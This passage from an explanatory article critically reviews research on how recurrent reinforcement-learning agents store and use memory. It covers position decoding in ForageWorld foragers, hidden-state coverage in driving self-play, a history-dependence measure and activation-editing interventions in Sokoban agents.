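| Earlier drinking there | 0.01 | +1% (could be chance) |

The two large effects make sense, since agents returned to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. The smaller effects are less certain. The paper describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent longer, but the coefficient is negative. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add in an April 2026 account that the preference for patches with uncertain positions appeared only in some runs.

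The model also explains little of the agents' behaviour. Its published fit implies that it typically assigned the actual outcome a probability of 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. More importantly, it has no term for distance. A patch the agent left recently is probably close by, and even an agent wandering at random would reach nearby patches more often. Adding distance to the model would show how much of the preference for recent patches depends on memory.

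The agents learned in stages, which the reward curve only partly shows. Early in training, they stayed near the starting point for long periods. After about 20,000 rounds of PPO updates, they began to travel further, balance food and water better and make many more tools, all at around the same time. Their defence against predators improved more gradually.

The researchers interpret the sudden change as the appearance of higher-level strategies, but they also removed some of the agents' weights at step 20,000. The timing could be a coincidence, because they chose a point at which agents had begun to perform reasonably well. Tracking the same behaviours in agents that kept all their weights would show whether the change still happens.

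Some differences between versions of the agent also didn't appear in the reward. Agents that could see only ahead ended with similar rewards to agents that could see all around, but they searched more densely and began travelling far from their starting point earlier in training. The behavioural data for these agents cover only early and middle training. Agents that couldn't harm predators survived about as long as those that could, so they apparently stayed alive by avoiding predators rather than fighting them. Removing memory did affect the reward. Agents without recurrent networks got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

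### Decoding past and future positions

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested what the hidden state contains by training decoders to predict from it the agent's past and future positions.

1. Run the trained agent in new arenas with its weights frozen. At every step, record its position and the 512 numbers in its hidden state, $h_t$.
2. Choose a time offset $k$, such as 50 steps into the future, and pair each hidden state with the agent's position at that offset.
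3. Fit a linear decoder, $f(h_t) = A h_t + b$, which multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds them up, once for each coordinate.
4. Use the first 75 percent of each episode for fitting and the last 25 percent for testing, because neighbouring steps are so alike that a random split would make the test too easy.
5. Compare the decoder's typical error with a baseline calculated from how far the agent moves on average.
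6. Repeat for other offsets, into both the past and the future.

The fitting method is ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{i} \lVert Y^i_{t+k} - f(h^i_t) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert^2$$

where $Y$ is the true position and $\alpha$ sets a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, units that stay inactive for whole episodes could receive arbitrary weights.

The decoders beat the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. The upper end is about the average time between meals, 95 steps. A single decoder worked across many arenas. Accuracy improved over training and was higher in networks with most of their weights removed. The decoders could not predict position relative to the direction the agent was facing better than chance.

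Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the prediction of future positions a strong indicator of planning. According to the April 2026 account, agents plan their returns to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead, but the decoding extends only to about 100 steps.

A decoder can predict future positions without any plan in the hidden state, though, if it can recover the current position. The arena has edges and the agents often return to the middle, so an agent far to the east will probably be further west a hundred steps later. Suppose that positions along one axis have variance $\sigma^2$ and that positions $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho$. The average squared errors from guessing that the agent stays put, and from the best linear guess based only on its current position, are

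$$2\sigma^2(1 - \rho) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2(1 - \rho^2)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the second method's typical error is 13 percent lower than the first's. If the baseline in effect predicts that the agent stays where it is, a decoder could beat it by this much without any information about where the agent intends to go. Using the agent's recent direction of travel would lower the error further.

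A stricter test would give a second decoder the agent's true position and recent movements, and check whether a decoder given the hidden state predicts future positions better than that one does. The same comparison would help with past positions, which are also easier to guess when the current position is known.

### Where the position code came from

In agents trained without the extra task of predicting position, decoding accuracy fell to chance, so reward alone did not produce a position code that a linear decoder could find. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which in the November 2025 version still attributes the agents' planning-like behaviour "purely" to "emergent dynamics". The extra task trained the network to predict only the agent's current position, so past and future positions were not direct targets, though the current position automatically carries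 some information about them.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. Agents trained without the extra task earned less reward in the largest arenas but just as much in small ones. According to the paper's appendix, their movement patterns barely changed, but according to the April 2026 account, the task produced complex, animal-like behaviour. If the appendix is right, agents can explore in loops and return to food without this kind of position code. They might use landmarks, or store their position in a form that a linear decoder misses.

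The layout of the ForageWorld network also allows an agent to store its position without using it to act. One part of the network turns the hidden state into a predicted position and another turns it into an action. As a simplified example, suppose the second part calculates its preferences among actions as $W h$, where $W$ is a table of weights. If $u$ is a change to the hidden state for which $W u = 0$, then

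$$W(h + u) = W h$$

Changing a policy's hidden state along some directions has no effect on the action at that step. If the network stored position only along those directions, a decoder could read it perfectly even though it had no effect on the agent's immediate action. It could still affect later actions, because each hidden state feeds into the next.

### How much of the hidden space a policy uses

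The difference between stored and used information also affects measures that describe the hidden states as a whole. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars. In each episode, half the cars received extra reward for putting their three nearest neighbours in situations where the policy was less certain, and the other half learned to drive among them. During testing, every car drove normally.

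The researchers recorded the hidden states of the resulting policy and of a policy trained by ordinary self-play. They reduced each state to three numbers, its position along the three directions in which the states varied most, and divided that space into 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cells. Coverage here refers to regions of the network's activity rather than places in a maze.

| | New method | Ordinary self-play |
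|---|---|---|
| Cells visited | 35.7% | 19.3% |
| Directions needed to capture 95% of the variance | 110 | 94 |
| Total variance | 34.33 | 33.25 |
| Score on nuPlan driving scenarios | 99.12% | 97.97% |
| Score on Argoverse 2 driving scenarios | 82.39% | 78.03% |

The last two rows test zero-shot transfer, since both policies had trained only on Waymo scenarios. With four training runs per method, the 95 percent range for the difference is about 0.3 to 2 points on nuPlan and 0 to 9 on Argoverse 2. The scores also need some caution because the paper defines success as reaching the goal without a collision, yet reports a score of 99.1 and a collision rate of 9.5 percent on nuPlan.

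Marvi and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the wider coverage, but their experiment shows only that they occurred together in a comparison of two methods. The new method also randomly switches off parts of the network during training and adds a loss that forces the network's internal activity to encode which role a car is playing. Either could spread out the hidden states without improving the driving, as could a unit with no influence on the outputs.

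The coverage figure also uses only three directions, which may contain only a modest share of the activity's variance, since capturing 95 percent of it takes around a hundred. The researchers tested three other methods that transferred worse than ordinary self-play, and a version of ordinary self-play that randomly switches off parts of the network. Reporting coverage for all four would be an easy first check. If the methods that transferred badly also had high coverage, coverage couldn't explain the difference in transfer.

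### Holding the observation fixed

One way to test whether an agent uses its memory is to give it two different histories and then show it exactly the same thing. If its choices differ, it must be using something it stored. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, turns this into a measure:

$$d(\pi) = \sum_a \left| R_\pi(a \mid p_0, o^*) - R_\pi(a \mid p_1, o^*) \right|$$

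Here $o^*$ is the shared observation, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two histories, and $R_\pi$ is the average probability that the policy takes action $a$ after each history.

Suppose the colour of a light at the entrance to a maze shows which corridor contains a predator, but the fork further on always looks the same. An agent that ignores the light has a $d$ of 0. An agent that always remembers the colour and avoids the predator has a $d$ of 2, the maximum. An agent that goes left 90 percent of the time after one colour and 10 percent after the other has a $d$ of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

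Galozy proves that a low $d$ limits how well a policy can do when the frequencies of the two cases change. The proof can be tightened slightly. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one action gains the others must lose, and no single action's probability can differ by more than $d/2$. If a wrong choice costs at least $\Delta$ and the best possible return is $V_{\max}$, then

$$\text{worst-case return} \le V_{\max} - \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

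Galozy's version has $d$ in place of $d/2$, so it sets no limit once $d$ reaches 1. If the return is 1 for the correct corridor and 0 for the wrong one, the tighter limit, with $d/2$, is 0.5 for the agent that ignores the light and 0.9 for the agent with a $d$ of 1.6. The second agent chooses correctly exactly 90% of the time, matching its limit.

In the main experiment, a recurrent agent saw a signal, went through a delay with distractions, and then had to give the matching answer while seeing an uninformative screen. Galozy first trained agents with both signals equally common until $d$ exceeded 1.9, then continued training with one signal more common than the other. The table shows averages over ten runs.

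| Share of episodes with the common signal | Final $d$ | Distance between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.94 | 2.81 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 2.58 |
| 95% | 1.74 | 2.44 |
| 98% | 1.37 | 2.05 |

When one signal appeared 98 percent of the time, the agents' return stayed near its best for that signal but fell for the rare one. The average return would barely change, because an agent that has forgotten the signal and always gives the common answer is still right 98 percent of the time. The drop for the rare signal was about as large in networks with four times as many units.

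This test is easier to interpret than decoding because it directly measures how memory affects action. However, it doesn't show where or in what form the network stores the signal, and the experimenter has to guess which histories are worth comparing.

### Changing the hidden state

To test whether a policy uses a piece of stored information, researchers can change that information inside the network and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent had no explicit model of the game for predicting the results of its moves.

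The agent's recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. Linear decoders learned to predict from a square's 32 numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. Control decoders trained on the visible board did far worse, so the first decoders weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves, and the agent had already worked out much of its future route.

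The decoded routes also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move. One would expect this if the agent used the time to plan, but it doesn't show that the agent follows the decoded route.

For that, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. Each decoder has a set of 32 weights, $w_k$, for every answer $k$, and adding these to the numbers for a square makes the network's activity look more like that answer:

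$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers added the decoder's weights for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares success rates for the decoders' weights and for random numbers of similar size, over 200 levels of each kind.

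| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, decoder weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, decoder weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random numbers are an important control because almost any disturbance might make an agent leave its usual path. With them, the agent took the long way in about 30 percent of levels, though results varied widely between the five random sets. The decoders' weights worked much more often, so the agent uses this information. The difference was clearest for boxes in the third layer, at 80.6 percent with the decoders' weights and 4.1 percent with random numbers.

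In the published examples, marking squares "never" changed the decoded route well beyond those squares within the first few moves. This suggests that the agent revised its plan, rather than simply avoiding the marked squares when it reached them.

Another kind of intervention removes information instead of replacing it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies 59 channels in a Sokoban-playing network that appear to hold planned paths. Disabling them cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. This shows that the network depends on those channels, but not that they hold plans, because disabling them could also disrupt something else. So the study also changed the channels' activity to see whether the agent's moves changed to match. This worked well for most groups of channels, but not for those thought to encode the agent's own movements.

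The same approach could settle whether ForageWorld agents navigate by the position that the decoders recover. If $A$ contains the weights of the decoder for the current position, the smallest change to the hidden state that moves the decoded position by $\delta$ is

$$h' = h + A^{\top}(A A^{\top})^{-1}\delta$$

A researcher could wait until an agent sets off for a distant food patch, then edit its hidden state so that the decoded position shifts 20 cells east. If the agent steers by that position, it should arrive about 20 cells west of the patch. A random change of the same size to the hidden state should produce no consistent error. If the agent still went straight to the food, it might be navigating by something else, or it might have corrected its position from landmarks on the way. Repeating the shift at every step would help distinguish these explanations.
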